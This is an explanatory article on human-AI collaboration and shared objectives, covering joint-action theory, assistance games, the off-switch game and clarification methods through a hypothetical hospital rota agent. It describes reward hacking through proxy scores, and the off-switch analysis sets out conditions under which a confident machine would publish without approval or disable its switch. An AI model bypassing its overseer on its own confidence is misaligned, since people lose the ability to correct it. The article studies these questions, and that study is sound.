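# Human-AI collaboration and the problem of shared objectives

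## What it means for a person and a machine to share an objective

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to one result, such as a diagnosis, a piece of software or a timetable. The ambition dates from the early 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider pictured the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart wanted it to augment human abilities. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, traces both ideas to current design.

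Human-AI collaboration benefits the person only if the machine pursues what the person wants. A shared objective is a single goal by which people judge the results of both the person's actions and the machine's. This definition does not assume that a machine can want anything.

### The ward rota

In a hypothetical hospital ward, the manager draws up the next four weeks' staff rota with an AI agent, a program that can carry out a task in several steps. The agent reads staff records, proposes shifts and sends messages. The manager tells it to fill every shift and keep spending on agency nurses down. She also wants an experienced nurse on every night shift, a fair spread of nights, and no resignations, but her instruction does not mention these. Other people have interests in the rota too, including nurses with small children, patients and the hospital's finance office.

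Suppose the ward runs three shifts a day with four nurses on each, which makes 336 places to fill over the four weeks. The software company has set the agent's score to one point for each filled place, minus three for each place that goes to an agency nurse. Rota A fills all 336 places from the ward's own staff, partly by giving twelve night shifts each to three junior nurses who have never refused one. It scores 336. Rota B spreads the night shifts across the staff and puts an experienced nurse on each, but it uses six agency shifts and scores 318. An agent that maximises the score will propose A, but the manager would choose B if she saw both.

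The points rule is a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. A reward function could also describe the manager's preferences, although she could hardly write it down, and hers would rank B above A. The company's rule is therefore a proxy objective, a written or measured goal that stands in for the one someone means. Her typed instruction is also a proxy, since rota A satisfies it perfectly. A proxy that fits in January may not fit in February. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, list "proxy drift" among the weaknesses of AI systems that track goals. On the ward, a flu outbreak could make spare cover worth far more than any saving on agency staff while the points stayed the same.

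A developer can use a score in training, adjusting the system until its behaviour scores higher, or state the score in the system's instructions. Either method produces a policy, a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. The rota agent's policy might include offering a sick nurse's shift to colleagues short of their contracted hours before contacting the agency.

The agent may also hold a belief about its partner's goals, assigning a probability to each possible goal. It might put 70 per cent on the manager caring most about cost and 30 per cent on her caring most about fairness, then revise those figures when she rejects rota A. Assistance games are formal models of how such learning could work. In them, a person and a machine share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start.

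A principal is a person or body on whose behalf the machine acts. The manager and the hospital that pays for the agent are both principals, and they may disagree. The nurses have to live with the rota but are not principals, so a nurse who asks the agent for a shift swap is dealing with software that acts for her employer. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that a machine may have a good deal of independence over means, but at least one human always chooses the ends, and that human's interests may differ from those of the people who deal with the machine.

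### Acting together and acting side by side

Philosophers have long argued about what it takes for people to do something together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts a case from John Searle. People scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as part of an outdoor dance performance. Only the dancers act together, and Searle explains the difference by saying that each dancer has a special "we-intention" that no combination of ordinary individual intentions can replace.

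Michael Bratman thinks ordinary intentions are enough, provided they connect in the right way. In a 1992 paper, he named three marks of shared cooperative activity, which Hoffman (2003) lists in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) restates the theory with five building blocks. Applied to the ward, these mean that the manager and her partner each intend that they draw up the rota together. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which excludes forcing or bypassing the other. They intend their detailed plans to mesh, and to respond to each other along the way. Each will persist, other things equal, only if the other does. All of this is largely in the open between them.

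A common goal most often falls short of joint work because the parties' plans do not mesh. In the encyclopedia's example, two people both intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple. They agree on the stated goal but do not share an intention. A manager and an agent that both aim at "a full rota" can be in the same position.

Bratman does not require partners to have the same reasons. The encyclopedia gives the example of legislators from rival parties who pass a law together, each for reasons the other finds unacceptable. But Bratman does say that each participant treats the success of the joint activity as a common standard. The rota agent falls short of this because its points rank A and B in the opposite order to the manager's judgement. It is less clear whether a machine could ever meet the five conditions. Bratman writes about human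 beings, but he offers the conditions as sufficient, not necessary, and allows that other psychological mechanisms might serve the same function, so his theory does not exclude machines by definition.

### The duty to tell the partner

Computer scientists needed an account precise enough to build into a program. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with two drivers, A and B. A leads and B follows until B knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises he has no idea where B lives, he must give up the plan, but nothing in these intentions requires him to stop and tell B. Even if both drivers mean well, B might pull over with engine trouble and A might drive on, thinking that B now knows the way.

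Their remedy starts from the commitment of a single agent to a goal, call it *p*. The agent believes that *p* is not yet true, wants it to become true, and goes on wanting it until it believes that *p* is true or never will be. (The full definition also lets the commitment lapse if the reason for it disappears.) Putting "team" in place of "agent" does not work, because one member may discover privately what the other has no way of knowing. So Levesque and colleagues define a "weak goal", which a member has in any of these situations:

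- The member does not believe that *p* is true yet, and wants it to become true.
- The member believes that *p* is true, and wants this to be a mutual belief.
- The member believes that *p* can never be true, and wants that to be a mutual belief.

Mutual belief means that both partners believe something, believe that the other believes it, and so on. Two partners have a joint commitment when they mutually believe that *p* has not yet been achieved and that both want it. Each must also be able to count on the other to keep at least the weak goal until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing. It follows as a theorem that a partner who privately learns that the goal has been achieved or is impossible acquires a new commitment to make that known.

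Suppose the agent on the ward works out that rest rules and booked leave make the last weekend impossible to cover without agency nurses. If its goal were only individual, it could leave that weekend out and hand over the rest of the rota without comment. A joint commitment requires it to tell the manager, just as she must tell the agent if she decides to close six beds. Both must also report success. Levesque and colleagues remark that a party to a contract must both meet the agreed goal and be prepared to show that it has done so.

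Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast the convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate through signs and rules but wouldn't be called a team. Their theory is idealised in assuming that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually, and that an agent who has judged a goal impossible never reconsiders. Friedenberg and Halpern, in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, later disputed the need for unlimited levels of beliefs about each other's beliefs. They show by example that joint behaviour can occur without them, and describe weaker variants that can suffice. Their objection concerns how much mutual belief joint action needs, so it leaves intact the practical case for telling a partner that a goal is impossible.

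### Common ground

Highly automated flight management systems have often left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) treat such episodes as failures of joint activity and ask what people need to work together. They need what the paper calls a Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to pursue shared goals and to signal before dropping out. They must be able to predict each other, and to redirect each other as conditions change. They also need common ground, which is the knowledge about the task and each other that they share and know they share.

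The "know each other to know" part is easy to overlook. During an army exercise that the paper describes, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called that person to check. A display that everyone can read does not create common ground until people know who has read it. The rota agent may have the whole leave calendar while the manager knows that a senior nurse is about to hand in her notice. Until they share this information, they are planning from different facts about the same ward.

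Several of the ten challenges follow from this. An agent should model its partners' intentions, make its own status and intentions plain, interpret their signals, negotiate goals when circumstances change, and help direct attention without sending people too many messages. Some of these demands conflict. Klein and colleagues note that the more a system adapts to its operator, the harder it may become for the operator to predict. They also describe automation that compensates for ice on a wing without any visible sign until it nears its limit and an unprepared crew has to take over. A rota agent could similarly hide a staff shortage by moving the same few willing nurses to cover each new absence, so that the manager learned of the shortage only when no more moves were possible.

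In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact. At best, they thought, a machine might join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally. The point about language is now dated, since Gonzalez and colleagues describe current systems that converse and adjust their suggestions to what people do. But fluent conversation does not show that a system has accepted the joint goal, which the compact also requires.

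### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree over whether a machine that did all this would be a teammate, and some think the word misleads however capable the machine becomes. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known advocate of treating machines as tools. His main complaint, as McCarthy (2024) reports in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, is that talk of teammates encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of exploiting what computers do differently. Shneiderman prefers "supertools", for which a person can take responsibility. Sarkar (2023) argues in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* that the word "collaboration" unfairly gives the machine credit that belongs to the people whose labour went into it. Evans, Robbins and Bryson add that collaborators are supposed to have similar status, which a person and a commercial product do not.

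Defenders of the term "teammate" answer that its critics confuse two ideas. McCarthy says a machine can be a teammate *of* humans without being a *human* teammate. Search-and-rescue dogs work in teams with people, and nobody expects them to reason like people. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) argues that members of human teams differ in authority and responsibility, so calling an AI system a teammate need not give it control. Gonzalez and colleagues also favour the team vocabulary, and they would have humans set the goals and approve consequential decisions because a machine cannot bear responsibility.

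Some definitions of a human-AI team depend on how the user sees the AI system. The review *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* quotes one from O'Neill and colleagues, which says there is no team unless people recognise the system as a member. This looks like a weak test. McCarthy cites evidence that people ascribe minds and intentions to machines with very little prompting, so they could recognise a system as a team member even if it were working towards the wrong goal.

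Comparing the two sides' design advice is more useful than comparing their metaphors. Advocates of tools want predictable results and clear responsibility, and they want the person to preview an action, start it and then manage its execution. A rota tool built this way would show the manager draft rotas, let her set the weights on cost and fairness, and send nothing out until she approved it. Advocates of teammates expect more initiative. Their agent would ask whether a fair spread of nights matters more than the agency bill, and would point out that this month's instruction conflicts with a promise she made to the staff. Both designs leave the decision to her, but they differ over who has to notice that the written objective is wrong. The tool design relies on the manager to notice during her preview, while the teammate design gives part of that job to the machine, which helps only if the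 machine has a decent model of what she wants.

A third group, working in a tradition that goes back to David Woods in the 1980s, drops both labels and studies the person and the machine as a single system with measurable performance. This approach has some merit, given how loosely researchers use the word "team". Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team, from an AI assistant to groups in which people and machines work on a more equal footing. In one study, a person and an AI system checked faces at the door of a restricted building, and in another, two people and an AI system took reconnaissance photographs from the air. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer freely between such set-ups, and they complain that the standard definitions do not explain what sharing a goal with an AI system means, or whether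 that goal belongs to the task or to the team.

### Augmentation and synergy

Measuring the pair as a unit requires a baseline. Augmentation means that the person and the machine together do better than the person alone. Synergy is a harder test because it means that they do better together than either does alone. Gonzalez and colleagues call this complementarity and describe the evidence for it as mixed. McCarthy cites a 2019 experiment by Duros and colleagues on identifying chemical compounds with certain properties. Human chemists were right about 66 per cent of the time and the machine about 72 per cent. When human intuition guided the machine's data-gathering, accuracy rose to about 76 per cent. The combination therefore showed augmentation of about ten percentage points over the chemists and synergy of about four over the machine. If it had reached only 70 per cent, it would have augmented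 the chemists but still done worse than the machine alone.

Both figures depend on how success is measured. In chemistry this is straightforward, because a compound either has the desired property or doesn't. But on a hospital ward, a manager and an AI agent could score higher together than either would alone and still produce a rota that makes nurses leave.

Theorists study these questions by proving results about idealised partners. Experimenters pair people with machines to play games, make decisions and produce ideas. Field trials, records of deployed agents and surveys come closer to ordinary work, but they usually give researchers less control over what counts as success.

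## Formal models of a machine that must learn its partner's goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is one way for a machine to infer a person's goal from her behaviour. The algorithm assumes that the behaviour is close to optimal and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in using this method to build assistants. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by having the robot maximise her reward instead of its own. The second, more fundamental flaw is that watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn the task. To teach a robot, she would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, but an algorithm that assumes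 efficient behaviour will misread these actions.

Their alternative is the assistance game, in which both players earn the person's reward.

### The parts of the game

An assistance game consists of the following parts, with the hospital ward as the example:

- A set of states. A state could be the rota as it stands, together with the leave calendar.
- Two sets of actions. The manager can edit a shift, reject a draft or answer a question, while the agent can propose a change, send a message or publish.
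- A rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- A goal parameter, θ, which only the person observes. It might be the weight that the manager puts on fairness as against cost.
- One reward function, R(s, h, m; θ), which depends on the state *s*, the person's action *h*, the machine's action *m* and the goal.
- Starting probabilities for states and goals, which both players know, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

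At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies has the highest joint expected return, E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ at the second, and so on. The expectation averages over chance events and over the goals the person might have. The manager's policy can depend on θ, but the agent must act only on what it has seen.

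Economists have long studied a similar problem between employers and employees. In their models, the two sides disagree because employees have desires of their own. In an assistance game, the two sides differ only in what they know, so the problem would disappear if the designers could write down θ. Researchers assume that the machine's reward is the person's reward, and use the model to work out how the machine should behave while it doesn't yet know the details of that reward.

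### Why it pays the person to teach

The shared reward leads the person to teach and the machine to learn, though the definition requires neither. The paper illustrates this with a small example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. At the start, the robot treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

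Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes people always do what is best in isolation would see the two staples and infer that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the same robot infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own move and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

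A robot that knows people will do this should interpret "one of each" as consistent with a range of goals. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) to her, while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is. These values are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.45, and the same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, or about 0.55. In the optimal pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between those two values, so that choice signals to the robot that she has little preference either way.

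Similarly, a ward manager could take the time to move a junior nurse's third night shift in a row, which she might otherwise have let pass, in order to get better drafts later. This works only if the agent treats her edit as a hint about what she wants in general.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. One demonstrator maximised its own reward, typically by going straight to the best spot and staying there. The other chose a more informative route through several good areas, and the robot that watched it later performed better. The robot did best when it expected a slightly imperfect demonstrator, since many different goals can produce the same perfect route. Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment is evidence about what helps this kind of learner but provides little evidence about how people teach.

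### The human model

The best pair of policies is very hard to compute when both players hold private information. In an assistance game the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this reduces the problem to one for a single planner. The reduced problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts step by step without seeing the whole state and keeps probabilities for the part it cannot see, which here is θ. The current state and the machine's belief about θ are all the planner needs from the history to act well.

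That proof relies on an imaginary coordinator who gives both players their policies before the person learns her goal. The paper acknowledges that this is infeasible in reality, since nobody can program a ward manager to follow a policy. Designers therefore usually assume a fixed human model, which gives the probability of each action a person might take for each goal she might have. The person then becomes part of the environment, and only the machine's planning problem remains. Even that problem is too hard to solve exactly in large settings, and AssistanceZero, an algorithm from 2025, approximates the solution.

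Everything the machine learns about the goal now depends on the human model. Take the rota agent that assigns a 70 per cent probability to cost being the manager's goal and 30 per cent to fairness, and then sees the manager reject rota A. Suppose that, under the human model, a cost-minded manager would reject it 10 per cent of the time and a fairness-minded one 80 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of fairness rises to 0.24 / (0.07 + 0.24), or about 77 per cent. If the model instead treats cost-minded managers as irritable people who reject 40 per cent of such drafts, the same rejection raises the probability of fairness only to 0.24 / (0.28 + 0.24), or about 46 per cent, and the agent goes on favouring cheap rotas.

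### Permission to publish

A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to bypass anyone who might switch it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. This holds even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. In the game, a machine with a plan can carry it out at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the plan and wait for the person to approve it or switch the machine off.

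On the ward, the agent plans to publish a finished rota to all the staff. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the rota is good, in which case publishing is worth +10 to the manager, and a 0.4 probability that it contains something she would hate, in which case publishing is worth −8.

| The agent's choice | If the rota is good (0.6) | If the rota is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 10 | −8 | 2.8 |
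| Scrap the draft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a manager who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a manager who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −8*e* | 6 − 9.2*e* |

Waiting for a manager who makes no errors has an expected value 3.2 higher than publishing, which is the expected loss her veto prevents (0.4 × 8). The agent needs no separate instruction to respect the veto, because it is pursuing her reward and her decision is evidence about that reward. The general theorem is that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

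If the manager makes mistakes, blocking a good rota or approving a bad one with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth 6 − 9.2*e*. This falls to 2.8, the value of publishing immediately, when *e* is about 0.35. If she errs more often than that, an agent devoted to her interests will publish without asking.

The threshold depends heavily on the agent's confidence. If it were 95 per cent sure that the rota was good, publishing would be worth 9.1 and waiting 9.5 − 9.9*e*, so it would bypass her if her error rate were just over 4 per cent. If it were completely sure, any error rate above zero would be enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. The same reasoning is alarming when the machine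 is confident but wrong.

A fixed error rate is crude, because people tend to get important decisions right more often than trivial ones. The paper also considers a "noisily rational" person, who approves a plan worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means more noise. With β at 5, the manager approves the good rota about 88 per cent of the time and the bad one about 17 per cent, and waiting is worth roughly 4.7. With β at 20, the manager approves the good rota about 62 per cent of the time and the bad one about 40 per cent, and waiting is worth about 2.5, which is less than the value of publishing at once.

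When the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average responsiveness of the person) − |μ| × (probability that she overrides the machine's best guess).

Responsiveness is how much the person's chance of approving rises as the plan gets better. The first term is what the machine gains because her overrides depend on U. The second is what it would lose if they came at random. If her choices have nothing to do with U, the first term is zero and waiting has no advantage.

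Making the machine extra unsure of its partner's goal lowers the value it can deliver, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. A rota agent with no idea what the manager wants would defer to her on everything, including which of a million bad drafts to show her first. The paper recommends representing the real uncertainty accurately, because too little makes the machine hard to correct and too much makes it ineffective.

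The result depends on several assumptions. The machine must already be aiming at the manager's reward, and it must allow that it could be wrong. The manager must understand what the draft contains and choose according to her interests. Waiting must do no harm. If a day's delay lost the ward 4 points because staff were waiting to book childcare, even an errorless manager would not be worth waiting for. She must also be the only source of information about the goal. If the agent could learn more from another source, such as staff emails, it might have a reason to disable the switch, read them and then decide for itself. Finally, the game has only one round. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that the original analysis treats the human as an irrational player and calculates the robot's best action only under unrealistic assumptions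 about probabilities. They recast the problem in fully game-theoretic terms.

### When to ask

Assistants built on language models face a milder version of this choice many times a day, when a user makes an ambiguous request and the assistant must either act on its best guess or ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) turns the assistance game into a procedure for deciding between the two, called REVOIR.

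Suppose the ward manager types "Give Amara Monday off". The agent assigns a 70 per cent probability to her meaning next Monday and 30 per cent to her meaning every Monday. The right action is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If the agent acts on the likelier reading, the expected value is 7. If it asks first, it can take the right action, but the manager has to read and answer the question, which reduces the value by 1. That leaves 9, so the agent should ask.

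The calculation changes if Amara can correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose that a correction reduces the payoff by 2. Acting at once then yields 10 in seven cases out of ten and 8 in the other three, an average of 9.4, so the agent does better not to ask. This holds as long as a correction reduces the payoff by less than about 3.3. It would not hold if Amara had already booked a holiday based on the wrong rota.

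REVOIR makes this comparison with a language model supplying the estimates. In the question-answering test described below, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model proposes five guesses at what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores become a belief.
2. It drafts several questions, simulates how a user with each intention would answer, and estimates how good its response would be after each answer.
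3. It estimates the value of responding now, including what it would learn from a correction if the user can give one.
4. It subtracts the costs and asks only if asking comes out ahead.

A common alternative is for the assistant to keep asking whichever question most reduces its uncertainty until it is confident enough. This can waste the user's time. For example, an assistant drawing up a rota may have no idea whether Amara prefers texts or emails, but the answer would not change the rota.

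The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, with one language model playing the user and another scoring the answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, and with the first answer ending the conversation, REVOIR's best setting scored 0.553 after asking an average of 5.6 questions, while answering immediately scored 0.495. A version that was given the correct answer and reworded it scored only 0.619, which left little room for improvement. One competing method scored higher, at 0.564, but it generated 20 attempts at each step and took a vote, which used more than three times as much text.

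REVOIR also adjusted when users could correct it. At one intermediate limit on message length, questions and corrections together fell from 5.2 per conversation to 3.6 because corrections replaced some questions. At the tightest limit, the number of questions halved but the total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. Ordinary "reasoning" models behaved differently. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised their reasoning effort, the models generally asked fewer questions and appeared to use the extra effort to polish an answer.

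The second test, ADAPT, has an agent prepare meals in a simulated household for someone with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of the preferences of simulated people who were new to it, and 59 per cent for those whose profiles it had as examples. A model trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat a policy of always asking by about six points.

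With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, however, answering immediately beat every method that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the model listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring rules did not penalise length, so covering every reading of a question was a good way to score well. The score is a proxy for what users prefer, and whether they prefer a list or a clarifying question varies from user to user.

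Every user in these tests was simulated. Nine people read logged conversations from the first test and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases, but they rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Real users might therefore send fewer corrections than the simulated ones did, which would give an assistant that relies on corrections less to learn from. The method held up reasonably well when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of the requests for clarification. However, the method looks only one step ahead and does not yet mix questions freely with actions during a task.

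### Learning each other's signals

The signal in the office-supplies example works only if both players attach the same meaning to it, and the original model does not explain how they come to do so. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether two players can learn a shared meaning through practice. In each of T rounds, the person has a goal, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the goal and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

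If the manager has ten possible goals and five ways of marking up a draft, and the agent has five possible responses, there are 5¹⁵ possible conventions (pairs of policies), or about 30 billion. The paper measures success by "assistance regret", which compares what the players earned with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds.

The main theorem gives efficient algorithms for both players with α equal to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If a convention could have earned 0.9 per round, the algorithms therefore guarantee about 0.57 per round in the long run. Regret against that benchmark grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two sides start with a shared codebook linking sequences of the person's actions to the assistant's policies, regret grows only as the square root of T. Ignoring constants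 and logarithms, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.1 per round without the codebook and 0.01 with it.

A companion theorem shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in all such games unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The players have identical interests, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding a good convention. The theorem concerns the worst case, and particular tasks may be much easier.

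The proof also suggests that the person should change her signals rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly when she does. The assistant can use any algorithm that tracks changes well enough, but the person has to use one that works out a joint plan from all her past goals and then plays her half of it. In the model, the assistant sees the reward after every round, which on the ward would mean an honest score from the manager for every draft. The person's goals may change over time, but not in reaction to earlier rounds. The paper proves that there are fundamental limits on learning if her goals do react to earlier rounds. This restriction matters because people often find out what they want by seeing results.

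### Getting the message in one round

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for cases where the person can make her goal clear with a single action. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are in place, and each of them will add one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

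Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. She puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is acting as if she were alone calculates that she would certainly do this if she wanted the first shape, and would do it half the time if she wanted the second. Its probability for the first shape rises to one third, which is still less than half, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, it would have built the wrong shape even more confidently. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the first shape is below one third, nothing she can do will get her that shape. Making the robot assume that she is more rational does not help, because the two goals overlap.

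A more sophisticated robot assumes that she has thought about how it will interpret her actions. If she wanted the second shape, she would put her block on top, since that removes all doubt and carries no penalty. A block at the side must therefore mean the first shape. The paper proves that this reasoning leads to an optimal pair of policies after each player has responded to the other once, provided that every goal has its own signal, signalling carries no penalty, and both players are perfectly rational in the limit.

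The person may not be thinking about the robot at all. With the paper's payoffs and the same probability of 0.2, a person who signals deliberately earns the full 2 points with the sophisticated robot. A person who wants the second shape and places her block without thinking will put it at the side half the time, and the sophisticated robot will then infer the wrong goal. Averaged over both goals, such a person earns 1.2 with the sophisticated robot and 1.6 with the simple one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier criticism along these lines and reply that their robot at least gives the person control over the outcome, however she uses it. That is fair for someone who has learned how the robot works, but they did not test it with people.

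### Good advice to a fallible user

An assistant that only makes suggestions can still do harm, even though the user can ignore them. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a simple example. A user can take a safe option worth 0.5 or go on to a second choice, where the right move earns +1 and the wrong one −1. An expert would go on and choose correctly. An inexperienced user left alone takes the safe option, but would pick at random if she reached the second choice.

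The assistant recommends the expert's moves, and the user follows each suggestion with probability α. If she ignores the first suggestion, she collects 0.5. If she follows it, she reaches the second choice, where following the advice earns 1 and guessing earns 0 on average. Her expected return is (1 − α)/2 + α², which exceeds 0.5 only if α is greater than 0.5. At α = 0.3 it is 0.44, so correct advice leaves her worse off than no advice.

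The trouble arises when someone carries out only the first step of a two-step plan. A rota agent might recommend that a ward manager dissolve the fixed night team and then rotate nights among everyone, which would be an improvement if she did both. If she dissolves the team but then backs out of the rotation, the ward has neither a night team nor a rotation.

Dieckow and Murena's remedy is for the assistant to plan around the user's actual behaviour. It estimates how often she accepts suggestions and what she does when she doesn't, then recommends whatever works best given both. In the example, it would recommend the safe option to anyone who follows fewer than half of its suggestions. They prove that if the assistant knows the user's behaviour, this never leaves her worse off than she would be alone. In their simulated grid world, an assistant that had to learn her behaviour during the task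 also beat expert advice when users accepted 30 per cent of suggestions or fewer. Performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions, and a designer confident in the product could easily make that mistake.

### What a proof can settle about people

A proof can refute a plausible general claim with a single counterexample. Dieckow and Murena's calculation shows that correct suggestions can do harm even when the user is free to refuse them. Proofs can also identify the quantities a designer needs to know, which would not be obvious without the theory. In the off-switch game, these are the machine's confidence and the person's error rate, and in REVOIR they include the burden of a question and of a correction.

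The theory does not specify how often the ward manager blocks a good rota or approves a bad one, and a rough average of the two error rates can mislead. Suppose she is so busy that she approves everything. She never blocks a good rota and never catches a bad one, so waiting for her is worth 2.8, the same as publishing without her. Any penalty for waiting then makes it better to leave her out. An experimenter would need to measure the two error rates separately and test whether they change with her workload or with how the agent presents the draft. The off-switch game assumes that the presentation does not affect her judgement, so it does not cover an assistant that interferes with what she sees.

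A proof cannot establish which human model fits. People may signal deliberately to one machine and not to another, or start doing so after a month's practice. Some critics doubt that people have a fixed reward function for a machine to learn. Even if they do, one machine may have to serve several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to this case, where people have different payoffs. Classic impossibility results about voting then apply, and people may have a reason to misrepresent what they want. If the ward manager and the finance office both teach the rota agent by example, each may exaggerate. Fickinger and colleagues explore a partial remedy in which people experience the results of the choices they demonstrate, so they lose something by misleading the machine.

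All these results also assume the machine already takes the person's reward as its objective. The software company's rota agent does not, and it is already certain about its points, so it has nothing to learn about them from the manager.

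## Why a shared objective is hard to specify

The obvious way to fix the rota agent is to add what its score leaves out, such as fairly shared night shifts and experienced staff on each shift. Lawyers and economists know this task from employment contracts, which also have to state in advance what one party wants from another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, begin with an ideal that economists call the complete contingent contract, which sets the reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Hardly anyone can write such a contract, though it would align the two parties perfectly.

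### Gaps in contracts

People writing a contract cannot foresee every circumstance, and thinking through the ones they can foresee often takes more effort than it is worth. Courts cannot check some things that matter, such as how carefully a nurse read a chart. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or trust a judge to fill it sensibly. Even a contract that looks complete can have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

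Most of these reasons apply to reward functions too. Designers overlook circumstances, decide that further engineering isn't worth the expense, or want something that no known technique can teach. When OpenAI rewarded a system with points in a boat-racing game, the system drove in circles to hit the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such failures as routine and largely unavoidable.

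Incomplete contracts can work because people also have obligations that aren't written down. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around this one because she knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose future work, and she would be ashamed to break it. Courts and custom supply these implied terms, and both parties can roughly predict them when they sign. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no implied terms, so it knocks over the vase in its path.

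A fixed penalty for disturbing things would not solve this. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, breaking the vase does not matter, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict what a particular community would condemn and count it as a loss.

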